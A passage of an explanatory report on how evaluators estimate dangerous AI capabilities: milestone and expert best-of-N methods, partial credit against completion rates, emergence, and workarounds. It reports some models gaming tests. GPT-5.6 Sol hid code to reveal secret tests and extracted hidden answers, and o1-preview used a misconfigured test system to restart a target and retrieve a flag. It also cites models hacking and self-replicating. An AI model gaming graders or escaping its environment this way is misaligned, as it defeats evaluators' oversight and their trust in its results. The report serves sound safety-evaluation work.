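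Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, measured how large such an error can be. They examined two methods that Phuong and colleagues had proposed for estimating success rates on very hard tasks. The milestone method is the one already described, with runs from a prepared state at the start of each stage. If the model passes stage i in sᵢ of N runs, the estimate is:

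P(T) ≈ (s₁ ÷ N) × (s₂ ÷ N) × … × (sₙ ÷ N)

The advantage is lower variance, meaning that the estimate changes less from one set of runs to another. Let pᵢ be the true conditional rate at stage i, and p the product of all of them. The variance of an estimate from N whole attempts is p(1 − p)/N, which equals p²/N × (1/p − 1). For the milestone estimate, Højmark and colleagues use the approximation:

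p²/N × [(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)]

The sum in square brackets is never larger than 1/p − 1, so the milestone estimate has the same variance or less. Suppose a task has two stages and the model passes each one time in 20. It completes the whole task one time in 400, so it would probably fail all of 100 whole attempts. With 100 runs at each stage, the evaluator would expect about five successes at each, and the variance would be roughly a tenth as large. This needn't take many more resources, since each run covers only part of the task.

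To see whether the estimates were also accurate, Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks that a model could complete. Most came from GAIA, a public set of problems for AI assistants, and involved using a command line, running code, and solving logic and mathematics problems. They picked tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should suit the milestone method. Each task had between two and eight milestones. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo the other four. The models made 100 attempts at each whole task and 100 runs at each milestone. Each run at a later milestone started from one of the model's own successes at the previous milestone.

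The researchers graded the whole attempts in two ways. Under ordered grading, an attempt succeeded only if the model submitted the correct value at every milestone, in order, and the correct final answer. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The measured success rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one task under ordered grading and on seven under outcome grading, where it was always above the interval.

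| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of interval | Measured rate, ordered grading | Measured rate, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating volumes of a gas | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Solving a chain of puzzles in folders | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Analysing a file of food sales | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Calculating with a Fibonacci number | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| Changing a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

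Some of the misses could be due to chance, but the gaps on the gas, folder and food sales tasks are much too large for that. On two of the seven tasks, the measured rate was less than two percentage points above the interval, which could easily be chance with 100 attempts. The one miss under ordered grading, on the program-changing task, comes from a single success. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

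The method goes wrong because it counts only some of the ways to succeed:

P(correct final answer) = P(finishing through the milestones in order) + P(finishing any other way)

The milestone method estimates only the first term on the right. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large program, where several problems might be equally good starting points, so any fixed order excludes valid solutions. In their experiment, the second term may also include attempts in which the model did the intermediate work but submitted it incorrectly. Running more tests would narrow the uncertainty interval, but the estimate would still be too low.

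An underestimate errs on the unsafe side when an evaluator is trying to show that a model can't do a task, because it makes the model look less capable than it is. On the gas task, an evaluator who used the top of the interval as a cautious upper limit would have reported 65%, but the model got the right answer 91% of the time. The same bias would be much less of a problem for someone trying to show that a model *can* do a task.

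The estimate can also be too high if evaluators prepare the starting states themselves. An engineer's copy of the website might be much tidier than one the model would produce, which would make configuration look easier than it would be in the whole job. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by using the model's own work as the starting state.

The study by Højmark and colleagues is small, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. Only one task had a success rate below 5% under outcome grading, although the method is meant for estimating rare successes. Newer models may find more alternative routes, which would increase the bias, or may pass nearly every stage, which would limit how large it could be. Evaluators therefore can't use these results to correct an estimate for a dangerous task today. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as tasks become more complex, because fixed milestones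 will cover a smaller share of the possible solutions.

### Scoring a model by how much help it needs

If a model never gets past one of the milestones, the method gives an estimate of zero. For such cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method, expert best-of-N. Each time the model has to act, it produces N possible actions. The evaluator ranks these by how probable the model considered them, and an expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks the action ranked i, the method counts the help as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, which is equivalent to multiplying the estimated success rate by:

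1 ÷ (i × (i + 1))

The factor is 1/2 if the expert takes the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The estimate for the whole task is the product of these factors.

The method wrongly halves the model's estimated chance of success at every step, even when the model needs no help. If a website move had 20 simple steps and the model's first choice was always right, the method would put the chance of success at (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, although the model would almost always succeed.

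Højmark and colleagues explain the error by comparing the method with importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events. Researchers make the event more common, then multiply each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of result x under normal conditions and q(x) is its probability under the altered ones. If nearly all of a model's possible actions would make progress, an expert's choice barely changes anything and the factor should be close to 1, but a factor based only on the action's rank can't account for this.

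No formula can reliably convert bits of help into success rates. If enough trivial steps, such as printing a greeting, were added to an easy task, the model would use as much help on it as on a hard task. The two tasks would then have the same score but very different success rates.

The researchers tried the method on the same ten tasks, with three runs per task and 16 possible actions at each step. Its estimates were lower than the measured success rates on all ten tasks and had little relation to them. In the simplest task, the model had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 96% of the time, but the method's estimate was 0.4%, which is the result of multiplying eight factors of 1/2. The experts' choices may still show where a model gets stuck, but an evaluator who took the estimates as probabilities would conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo is almost unable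 to do a task it nearly always completes.

### From benchmark scores to step probabilities

Evaluators may not be able to run the model even on single stages of a dangerous task. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues described a way to estimate the probability of each step from benchmark scores and expert judgement. They developed it for cyber attacks and think it could also work for other severe risks, including biological weapons.

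They first describe a scenario and break the risk into how many people might attempt the attack, how many attempts each would make, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm it would do. They split the attack into steps and estimate an attacker's chance of completing each one without AI. They then match each step to the most relevant benchmark, rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty, and select about five. For each selected task, they ask experts how likely an attacker would be to complete the step with a model that could solve tasks up to that difficulty but usually failed at harder ones.

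The method would work the same way for an inexperienced engineer moving a website with a model's help. Experts might estimate that the engineer has a 30% chance of configuring the server alone, 50% with a model that can restart a crashed site, and 80% with one that can rebuild a site from its error logs. An evaluator can join these points with a line and use it to find a probability for any model with a known benchmark score. A model that fails the harder benchmark tasks gets a lower probability, but not zero, since the engineer might succeed without it.

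The experts give their estimates twice, before and after discussing them, and state a range as well as a best guess. Murray and colleagues turn the ranges into probability distributions and repeatedly draw values from them to see how uncertain the final result is. For one route, the chance of success is the product of its steps. For several independent routes, it is:

P(at least one route succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₘ)

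They calculate any step that routes share separately, to avoid treating the routes as independent. They also ask experts for each step's probability assuming the earlier steps succeeded, as the chain rule requires, though experts may not really be able to imagine that situation.

Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term, the probability of success through a route nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't covered every route, but set the leak to zero for simplicity. In the website example, that would be like leaving out the automatic transfer and reporting 33% instead of 46%.

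An error that affects every step could be even more serious. If poor prompts make a model look worse than it is on all the benchmarks, every estimate will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such an error, if included in their calculations, would matter more than any other number. In the website move, raising the chance of passing each stage from 80% to 90% would raise the chance of finishing from 33% to 59%.

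The method can also take specialists up to a month of part-time work per scenario, but it lets anyone who disagrees with the final number find out which estimate to challenge.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that splitting an event into many stages makes people underestimate its probability. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that anyone unwilling to assign high probabilities to stages can make almost anything look impossible. Its example is a political nomination that prediction markets put at 75%. That implied something like an 80% chance that the candidate would win enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the party convention. A forecaster trained to avoid overconfidence might have thought 90% too high and so reached a total that was too low. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) also claims that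 estimates made in stages are systematically low.

The effect grows quickly with the number of stages. If a task has 20 stages and the model has a 97% chance of passing each, it will finish about 54% of the time. An expert who never gives a stage more than 80% would estimate at most about 1%.

People may also overlook what success at earlier stages implies about later ones. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each of the five stages of the website move, or weak, with a 50% chance. The average chance per stage is 70%, which gives 0.7⁵, or about 17%, for passing all five. But the correct answer is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.5⁵, which is about 31%. A model that has passed four stages is probably a strong one, so its chance of passing the fifth is about 87%, not the 70% assumed in the first calculation.

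Defenders of estimating each stage separately can reply that the chain rule is always true, so errors come from the numbers people put into it. A single overall guess depends on the same assumptions about dependence, retries and other routes, but doesn't show them. Murray and colleagues add that smaller steps are easier to estimate, can be matched to particular benchmarks, and show which uncertainties matter most.

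However, Murray and colleagues also recognise a drawback to splitting steps, which supports the critics. An expert who judges a broad step, such as whether an attacker will get access to a system, can draw on experience of how often people manage it by any method. Splitting the step forces the expert to name particular methods, and some will be missing. Experts may also imagine different methods for different substeps, so that the final number doesn't describe any real sequence of events. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid splitting a step when choosing the substeps would introduce more error than a single broad estimate. They also leave out steps that would be useful but aren't necessary, and avoid counting the same cause of failure twice.

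Experts can check whether splitting a task has distorted their estimate by rating a stage both as a whole and in parts. If they give the copying stage an 80% chance of success, they should give each of two equally difficult halves about 89%. If they give each half 80%, the estimate for copying the data falls to 64%, although nothing about the website or the model has changed. This check is especially useful when a developer wants to show that a model is incapable, because adding stages is an easy way to lower the estimate.

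## What does a partial-credit score say about completing the task?

When evaluators test a model on a whole task, or a safe version of it, the model often gets part of the way and stops. If they record only whether it finished, a model that stopped at the last step gets the same result as one that never started. Many evaluators therefore give *partial credit*, a score for the share of steps, checks or milestones the model completed.

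Suppose an evaluator divides the website move into ten steps and runs two models 100 times each. Model A always completes five steps and then stops. Model B completes all ten steps in half of its runs and none in the other half. Both models average five steps, but A never moves the website and B moves it half the time.

The average does put limits on the completion rate. Let n be the number of steps, k the average number completed, and c the share of runs that complete all n. The finished runs contribute nc steps to the average, so nc can't be more than k. The unfinished runs contribute at most n − 1 steps each, so k can't be more than nc + (n − 1)(1 − c), which simplifies to n − 1 + c. Rearranging gives:

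max(0, k − (n − 1)) ≤ c ≤ k ÷ n

If a task has ten steps, an average of five completed steps is consistent with any completion rate from 0 to 50%, and an average of nine with any rate from 0 to 90%. A very low average is more informative, because a model that averages 0.2 steps completed the whole task in at most 2% of its runs.

The upper limit is valid only if a run that finishes the task gets credit for every step. But the model may move the website by ordering the hosting company's automatic transfer, without doing most of the steps on the evaluator's list.

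### Four ways of giving partial credit

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In each task, the model must find weaknesses in a practice system and use them to retrieve a secret string called a flag. In the guided version, the model answers a series of questions, called subtasks, that lead towards the flag, with a limited number of actions and one answer per question. The last question asks for the flag. This produces three scores: whether the model gets the flag without the questions, whether it gets the flag with them, and what share of the questions it answers correctly.

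The questions indicate what to look for, and a later question can reveal an earlier answer. In one example, GPT-4o failed to identify the file that contained a flaw. The next question included the file's name, and GPT-4o then answered all the remaining questions correctly, including the one that asked for the flag. It scored 4/5 on the questions and full marks for the flag. GPT-4o could therefore get the flag with guidance despite missing a question. This doesn't show that it could have completed the task end to end without guidance, which only the score without questions measures.

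Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, used a weighted rubric to grade models' attempts to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. For each paper, they worked with one of its authors to break the job into a tree of requirements, with 8,316 pass-or-fail items across all the papers. A language model marks the items, and each higher level gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

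score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here s is the score on a part and w is its weight, which reflects the part's importance rather than its difficulty. The model receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but not the rubric.

Some items give credit for code that looks correct, some for code that runs, and some for producing the paper's results. A model can therefore earn credit for code that never reproduces anything. Starace and colleagues chose this scoring so that scores would rise gradually as models improved. They also offer a cheaper version that grades only the code, but for OpenAI's o1 model, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the code scores accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the full scores.

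A weighted average can also be high even when a necessary part has failed. Suppose a rubric for the website move gives copying the data a weight of 4, configuring the server 4, directing visitors to the new server 1, and checking the result 1. A model that does everything except direct visitors to the new server scores 90%, but visitors won't see the new site.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts the steps a model completes in a simulated attack on a practice network, known as a cyber range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a 32-step attack on one range, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The evaluators direct the model to attack and give it access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

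Tasks on a computer's command line often use final checks instead. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 6,078 such tasks in *FACET*, averaging about 23 checks each. The checks examine the files and software after the model has stopped. They mostly test the outcome rather than the exact commands, so a model can pass by using an unexpected method.

| Scoring design | What earns credit | Help the model receives |
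|---|---|---|
| Guided subtasks (Cybench) | Each correct answer | Questions that point towards the next step |
| Weighted rubric (PaperBench) | Each requirement met, according to its importance | The paper and clarifications, but not the rubric |
| Ordered steps (AISI's cyber ranges) | Each step of the attack | Access to the network at the start |
| Final checks (FACET) | Each check passed at the end | A working environment with the necessary files |

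### Average steps and completed attacks

AISI estimates that its 32-step range, The Last Ones, would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI charted both models' average steps without stating the figures.

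| Model | Reported | Average steps out of 32 | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Chart only | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | Chart only | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6's average partial-credit score alone is consistent with a completion rate of up to 50%, but its actual rate was 0%. The average for the April version of Mythos Preview is consistent with a rate of up to 69%, but its actual rate was 30%.

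Most of the difference between Mythos Preview's average and Opus 4.6's came from the three runs that Mythos Preview completed in April. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across all ten runs. The other seven account for about 124 steps, or about 18 each, which is only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16.

Ten runs are too few to measure a completion rate precisely. At 95% confidence, ten failures in ten runs rule out only completion rates above about 26%, so Opus 4.6 might have finished the range occasionally if AISI had run it more often. Mythos Preview's rise from three completions to six could also be due to chance, although the newer version did better on AISI's other range too.

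Completing the range is also easier than attacking a well-protected company. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders and that models faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### Steps the model never reached

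AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the sections on ordinary office computing. AISI cautioned that this failure did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking operational technology. In May, AISI reported that the newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

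The May result doesn't prove that the earlier version could have handled the industrial systems, since the model had changed. But the April failure wasn't evidence that Mythos Preview lacked that particular skill, because the model hadn't been tested on it.

A step's pass rate should include only the runs that reached it:

pass rate at step i = runs that passed step i ÷ runs that reached step i

A step's pass rate is the number of runs that passed it divided by the number that reached it, so a step that no run reached has no pass rate. A partial-credit score usually gives such steps zero, which treats missing results as failures. Suppose only six of 100 runs of the website move reached the ninth step, and three of those passed it. The model completed the step in 3% of all runs, but in 50% of the runs that reached it. The 50% may not apply to the other 94 runs, which might have involved harder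 websites.

If every route through a task requires an early step, getting stuck there is still evidence that the model can't complete the whole task. But if a later version of the model gets past that step, or someone does it for the model, the earlier scores are not evidence that the model will fail the later steps. To test those steps, an evaluator could start some runs with the earlier steps already done, as the milestone method does.

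*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) makes the same distinction in its analysis of why models fail. Its benchmark has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The researchers listed ten kinds of difficulty, including conflicting records and instructions that arrive partway through. In runs by three models, they labelled each relevant difficulty "Handled", "Blocked" or "Untested". A difficulty is untested if the model never reached it, failed for another reason or took a shortcut past it. Only a "Blocked" label is direct evidence that the difficulty stopped the model.

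### Failures close to success

When Shi and colleagues ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on their command-line tasks, it passed 89.4% of the individual checks but passed every check in only 1,270 of 6,066 completed runs (20.9%). In 54% of the unsuccessful runs, it failed just one or two checks. Often it had finished the main work but entered a wrong value or left out a secondary file.

The completion rate can't be calculated from the share of checks passed. If every task had 23 checks and each had an independent 89.4% chance of passing, the model would complete about 8% of tasks (0.894²³ ≈ 0.08). The real rate was more than twice as high, possibly because failed checks tended to occur in the same runs or because some tasks had far fewer checks than others.

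Shi and colleagues warn against treating the share of checks passed as an alternative measure of performance. Checks differ in importance, and a single mistake can fail several of them. One failed check may also cover a requirement that is very hard to meet. In the website move, "visitors can log in" might be a single check, but fixing the login system could take longer than the rest of the job.

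Some checks may pass before the model does anything. Shi and colleagues accept a task only if its checks fail as a whole at the start, but individual checks can still pass. For example, a check that the model hasn't damaged the company's original data would pass if the model did nothing. An evaluator can measure how much of a score comes from such checks by grading the untouched starting state.

Near misses weaken the case that a model can't do a task, but they weaken it less if the model makes the same mistake every time, because retrying then doesn't help. Shi and colleagues found that allowing three attempts instead of one raised the share of their tasks solved from 27% to 35%, so retries helped with some failures but left most tasks unsolved.

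In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) chose stages by how close the model had come to causing harm. They tested models that control robots, mostly in simulation, and recorded three events in order. "Attempt" means the robot started to engage with the task, "commit" means it reached a position where the harm was about to happen, and "success" means it completed the harmful action. Each event counts only after the previous one, so the success rate can't be higher than the commit rate, which can't be higher than the attempt rate.

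One task was to insert an object into an electrical outlet. The last column below divides the success rate by the commit rate.

| Robot model | Commit | Success | Success after commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORA | 62% | 34% | 55% |
| VLA-Adapter | 46% | 36% | 78% |

NORA came close to causing harm more often than VLA-Adapter but succeeded less often from that point, so it looks slightly safer when judged by success rate alone. Chen and colleagues explain that a robot can carry out most of a dangerous action and then fail because its grip slips or the object is slightly out of place. A better gripper might therefore raise NORA's success rate considerably, even if the model got no better at planning or following instructions.

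They also paired each hazardous task with safe tasks that required similar movements, which helps distinguish refusal from inability. After they trained VLA-Adapter on examples of refusing hazardous instructions, its average success rate on hazardous tasks fell from 22% to 1%, and its commit rate fell from 44% to 3%. Its success rate on the safe tasks was 25% before the training and 26% afterwards. The model evidently kept its physical skill, so a developer couldn't use the 1% to claim that the model was unable to do the hazardous tasks.

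### Two scores from the same benchmark

*OSWorld 2.0* reports both partial credit and completion. Its tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, which the evaluators apply to the final state rather than in a fixed order. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives the formulas. If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks:

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ N

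Binary = 100 × (number of tasks where sᵢ = 1) ÷ N

A model that earns 95% on every task has a partial score of 95 and a binary score of 0. In June 2026, the best published settings for three models gave these results:

| Model | Partial | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit, but Opus 4.7 finished 40% more tasks. No model in that comparison completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on those tasks remained high.

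Comparing a partial score with a completion rate can make progress look much faster than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which is more than three times Opus 4.8's completion rate of 20.6%. Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% is a closer comparison, but not an exact one, because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work offline. According to *RSIAgent*, that release has 82 such tasks, compared with 108 in the full set.

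OpenAI's own table allows a fairer comparison because it gives partial scores for both models on the same offline tasks, 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. It doesn't include completion rates, and a partial score of 72.6% is consistent with any completion rate from 0 to 72.6%. Developers can easily publish both scores. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports both for a model that scored 53.3% on partial credit and completed 21.2% of tasks.

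### Sudden abilities and smooth progress

The choice between giving partial credit and scoring only completion also affects whether a dangerous ability seems to arrive without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' performance.

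Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the website move has ten final checks, each with the same independent chance of passing:

| Chance of passing each check | Average checks passed | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
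| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but the chance of passing every check stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. An evaluator who recorded only completed moves could think the model had suddenly learned to move websites.

Schaeffer and colleagues set out the same idea for answers made of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Let N be the number of parameters in the model, L the number of tokens in the correct answer, and c and α constants, with α below zero. They assume that the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with the size of the model:

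p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

If a model gets each token right with probability p and errors are independent, its chance of getting a whole answer of L tokens right is about pᴸ, and the expected number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − p). As p increases, the chance of a fully correct answer rises more abruptly for longer answers, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls gradually at any length. Errors aren't really independent, so these formulas are approximations.

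"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring method can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, using arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family. When the whole answer had to be right, larger models seemed to gain the ability suddenly. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with model size. Testing on more questions showed that the smaller models got some answers exactly right, at rates above chance that the original tests had been too small to detect.

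The researchers then examined claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two all-or-nothing measures: whether the model's top choice was correct, or whether its answer exactly matched the target. For the LaMDA model family, the jumps in performance disappeared when the researchers used a score that accounted for the probability the model gave to the right choice.

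The paper doesn't claim that abilities never appear suddenly, and other papers have disputed how much it explains. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, denies that the claimed abilities "evaporate" and considers the paper's numerical threshold for counting a BIG-Bench result as emergent notably strict. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the warning about all-or-nothing scores but reports abrupt changes in small models even with continuous measures of what happens inside them.

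Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a sudden rise in the completion rate may matter for safety. A company gets little benefit from a website that passes nine checks but won't load. If a harmful outcome also depends on every step, the danger follows the completion rate, shown in the last column of the table, however smoothly the underlying skill improves. A measure that predicts progress well may therefore be a poor measure of harm. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences.

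However, some harm can happen before the task is complete. An attacker who steals a company's data but then fails to take over its network has still done serious damage. For a safety decision, evaluators should define completion as reaching the harmful outcome, which may come well before the last step on their list.

Partial credit can still give an early warning. In the table, the completion rate is only 3% when the model passes an average of seven checks. If the average then rises to eight, two more rises of similar size would bring the completion rate close to 100%. But this forecast assumes that the model improves on all the checks together. If it never passes one of them, its average could rise to nine while its completion rate stayed at zero.

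### What evaluators should report

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by showing where the runs stopped. Here is a possible report on 100 attempts at the website move, divided into its five stages:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed it | Pass rate | Time for an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | 100 | 90 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| Copying the data | 90 | 81 | 90% | 1 hour |
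| Configuring the server | 81 | 73 | 90% | 1 hour |
| Repairing what breaks | 73 | 4 | 5% | 5 hours |
| Checking the result | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 minutes |

The model completed an average of 2.5 out of five stages, which would give it a partial-credit score of 50%. The table shows that it completed the whole job in only 3% of runs and that repairs stopped it most often. The 75% pass rate for checking the result is very uncertain because it comes from four runs.

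How long each stage takes an engineer gives some idea of its difficulty. The first three stages make up more than half of the list but only about 30% of the work. Human times are an imperfect guide, so evaluators also need the model's own pass rates. AISI notes that AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

The report should also state the token budget and why each run ended. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. A run that ends because the model ran out of tokens is weaker evidence of a missing skill than one in which the model keeps repeating the same failed repair. If the evaluator records both simply as "stopped at stage four", a reader can't tell whether the model lacked a skill or just needed more tokens.

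## How can a model finish a task while lacking a skill thought necessary?

Pass rates may show that a model almost never manages to repair a website after moving it, but they don't establish that the repairs were necessary. The model could update the site's old software before the move, while everything still works, so that nothing breaks on the new server. This is a *workaround*, a route that avoids a step the evaluator thought necessary. The claim that a model can't do a task is true only if every route fails, so one successful workaround disproves it.

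### Six kinds of workaround

Evaluators often describe a task as a list of parts that must all succeed, called a *conjunctive decomposition*. Any such list includes assumptions about how the model will do the task, and each workaround below violates a different assumption.

| Workaround | In the website move | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | The model runs a migration tool instead of writing a copying script | The model must do every step with its own skill |
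| Obtaining a finished product | The model finds a ready-configured copy of the server in the company's storage | Someone must make everything the task needs during the task |
| Delegating to another model | The model has a better programming model write the script | The tested model's skills are the only ones available |
| Changing the order | The model updates the old software before the move | The steps come in a fixed order and are equally hard in any order |
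| Replacing skill with many attempts | The model tries every combination of server settings until the site loads | A model that doesn't know the answer can't find it |
| Exploiting a flaw in the environment | The model finds an administrator's password in a file that anyone can read | The environment allows only the routes its designers intended |

A finished product can let a model skip a step that a tool would only help it do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that models with no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, could break into another computer and start a working copy of a different model whose weights were publicly available. The models therefore didn't need to obtain their own weights to set up an AI system on a new machine. However, the conditions were permissive: the weights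 to be copied were already on the attacking computer, the prompt named the target, and the target had one easy, deliberately planted flaw and no defences.

A developer can't easily rule out delegation by testing its own model. The second model may come from another company, and perhaps nobody has tested it for the skill in question.

Repeated attempts can fully make up for a missing skill if the model can recognise success and the environment allows enough attempts. Suppose only one of a server's 200 possible combinations of settings works, and the model doesn't know which. If a component test allows one attempt, the model passes 0.5% of the time. If it can try the combinations one by one, it is certain to find the right one, after about 100 attempts on average. But if the server locks the model out after five wrong attempts, its chance falls to 5 in 200, or 2.5%.

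A flaw in the test environment may not exist outside the test. If the company keeps its password in a readable file, a model that uses the password has found a real way to move the website. But if the evaluators left the file there by accident while building a practice version, the model's success is weak evidence that it could do the real job.

The scoring may also be flawed. If a program checks only whether the new server's address shows the company's home page, a model could pass by making the new server fetch every page from the old one. The website would then go down as soon as the company switched off the old server.

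### Shortcuts in hacking exercises

In September 2024, OpenAI's *o1 system card* reported how two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, did on more than a hundred exercises from hacking competitions. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a flag from a deliberately flawed system. Most of the solutions the models found were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. The organisers had designed one exercise to require an advanced programming technique, and public solution guides showed only that technique, but a model solved the exercise with a simple one.

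A model that had failed a separate test of the advanced technique could still have retrieved the flag, even though an evaluator would have had unusually good reason to call the technique necessary. The people who built the exercise seem to have thought it was, and the published solutions all relied on it.

Overall, with 12 attempts at each exercise, the final version of o1-preview solved none of the college-level exercises but 7.3% of the professional ones. OpenAI explains that the professional set was much larger and more varied, and also mentions the shortcuts. An evaluator who assumed that a model must master college-level exercises before it can solve professional ones would have wrongly predicted a score of zero on the professional set.

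The score of zero was unreliable. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024), for the finished o1 model, reports that o1-preview scored 25% on college-level exercises after the company updated its evaluation methods.

In one attempt at another exercise, a version of o1-preview without the additional safety training got the flag without attacking the intended flaw. The target computer had failed to start because of a bug in OpenAI's test system. While looking for the target, the model found that a configuration mistake gave it access to the software that controlled the test machines. It tried to repair the target, failed, and then used that software to start a new copy in a way that revealed the flag. OpenAI described the behaviour as benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, but also noted that the model had responded to an impossible goal by gathering more resources.

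If the exercise was meant to measure whether a model can exploit flaws in running software, the model passed without showing that skill, because the software wasn't running. The result is more worrying if the exercise was meant to measure whether a model can steal a secret from a company's machines, since real companies also make configuration mistakes. Still, the route would have failed against a company without such a mistake, and one success in a broken exercise can't show how often a model would find a similar route elsewhere. OpenAI rated both models as low risk for cybersecurity, and in December it reported that it had not seen this kind of behaviour from the finished o1 on its cybersecurity tasks.

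A method that counts as cheating in a test may still work for an attacker. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", a model gets information that gives away the answer, for example by finding a published walkthrough of a hacking exercise. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the scoring, for example by crashing a server with a generic attack instead of using the particular flaw the evaluator intended. Such a crash would help an attacker who wants to shut a company down, though not one who wants to steal its data.

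A model can also finish a task by looking up the answer. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, give the example of testing whether a model can discover flaws in software. A model that finds a description of the flaw online shows only that it can use flaws others have discovered. That is enough to attack a company that hasn't fixed a known flaw, but the model can't look up a flaw that nobody has found. Cutting off internet access would prevent such lookups, but the test would no longer be realistic, because real attackers usually have internet access.

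### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time.

METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same standard software. It produced three estimates:

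| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (discarding those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

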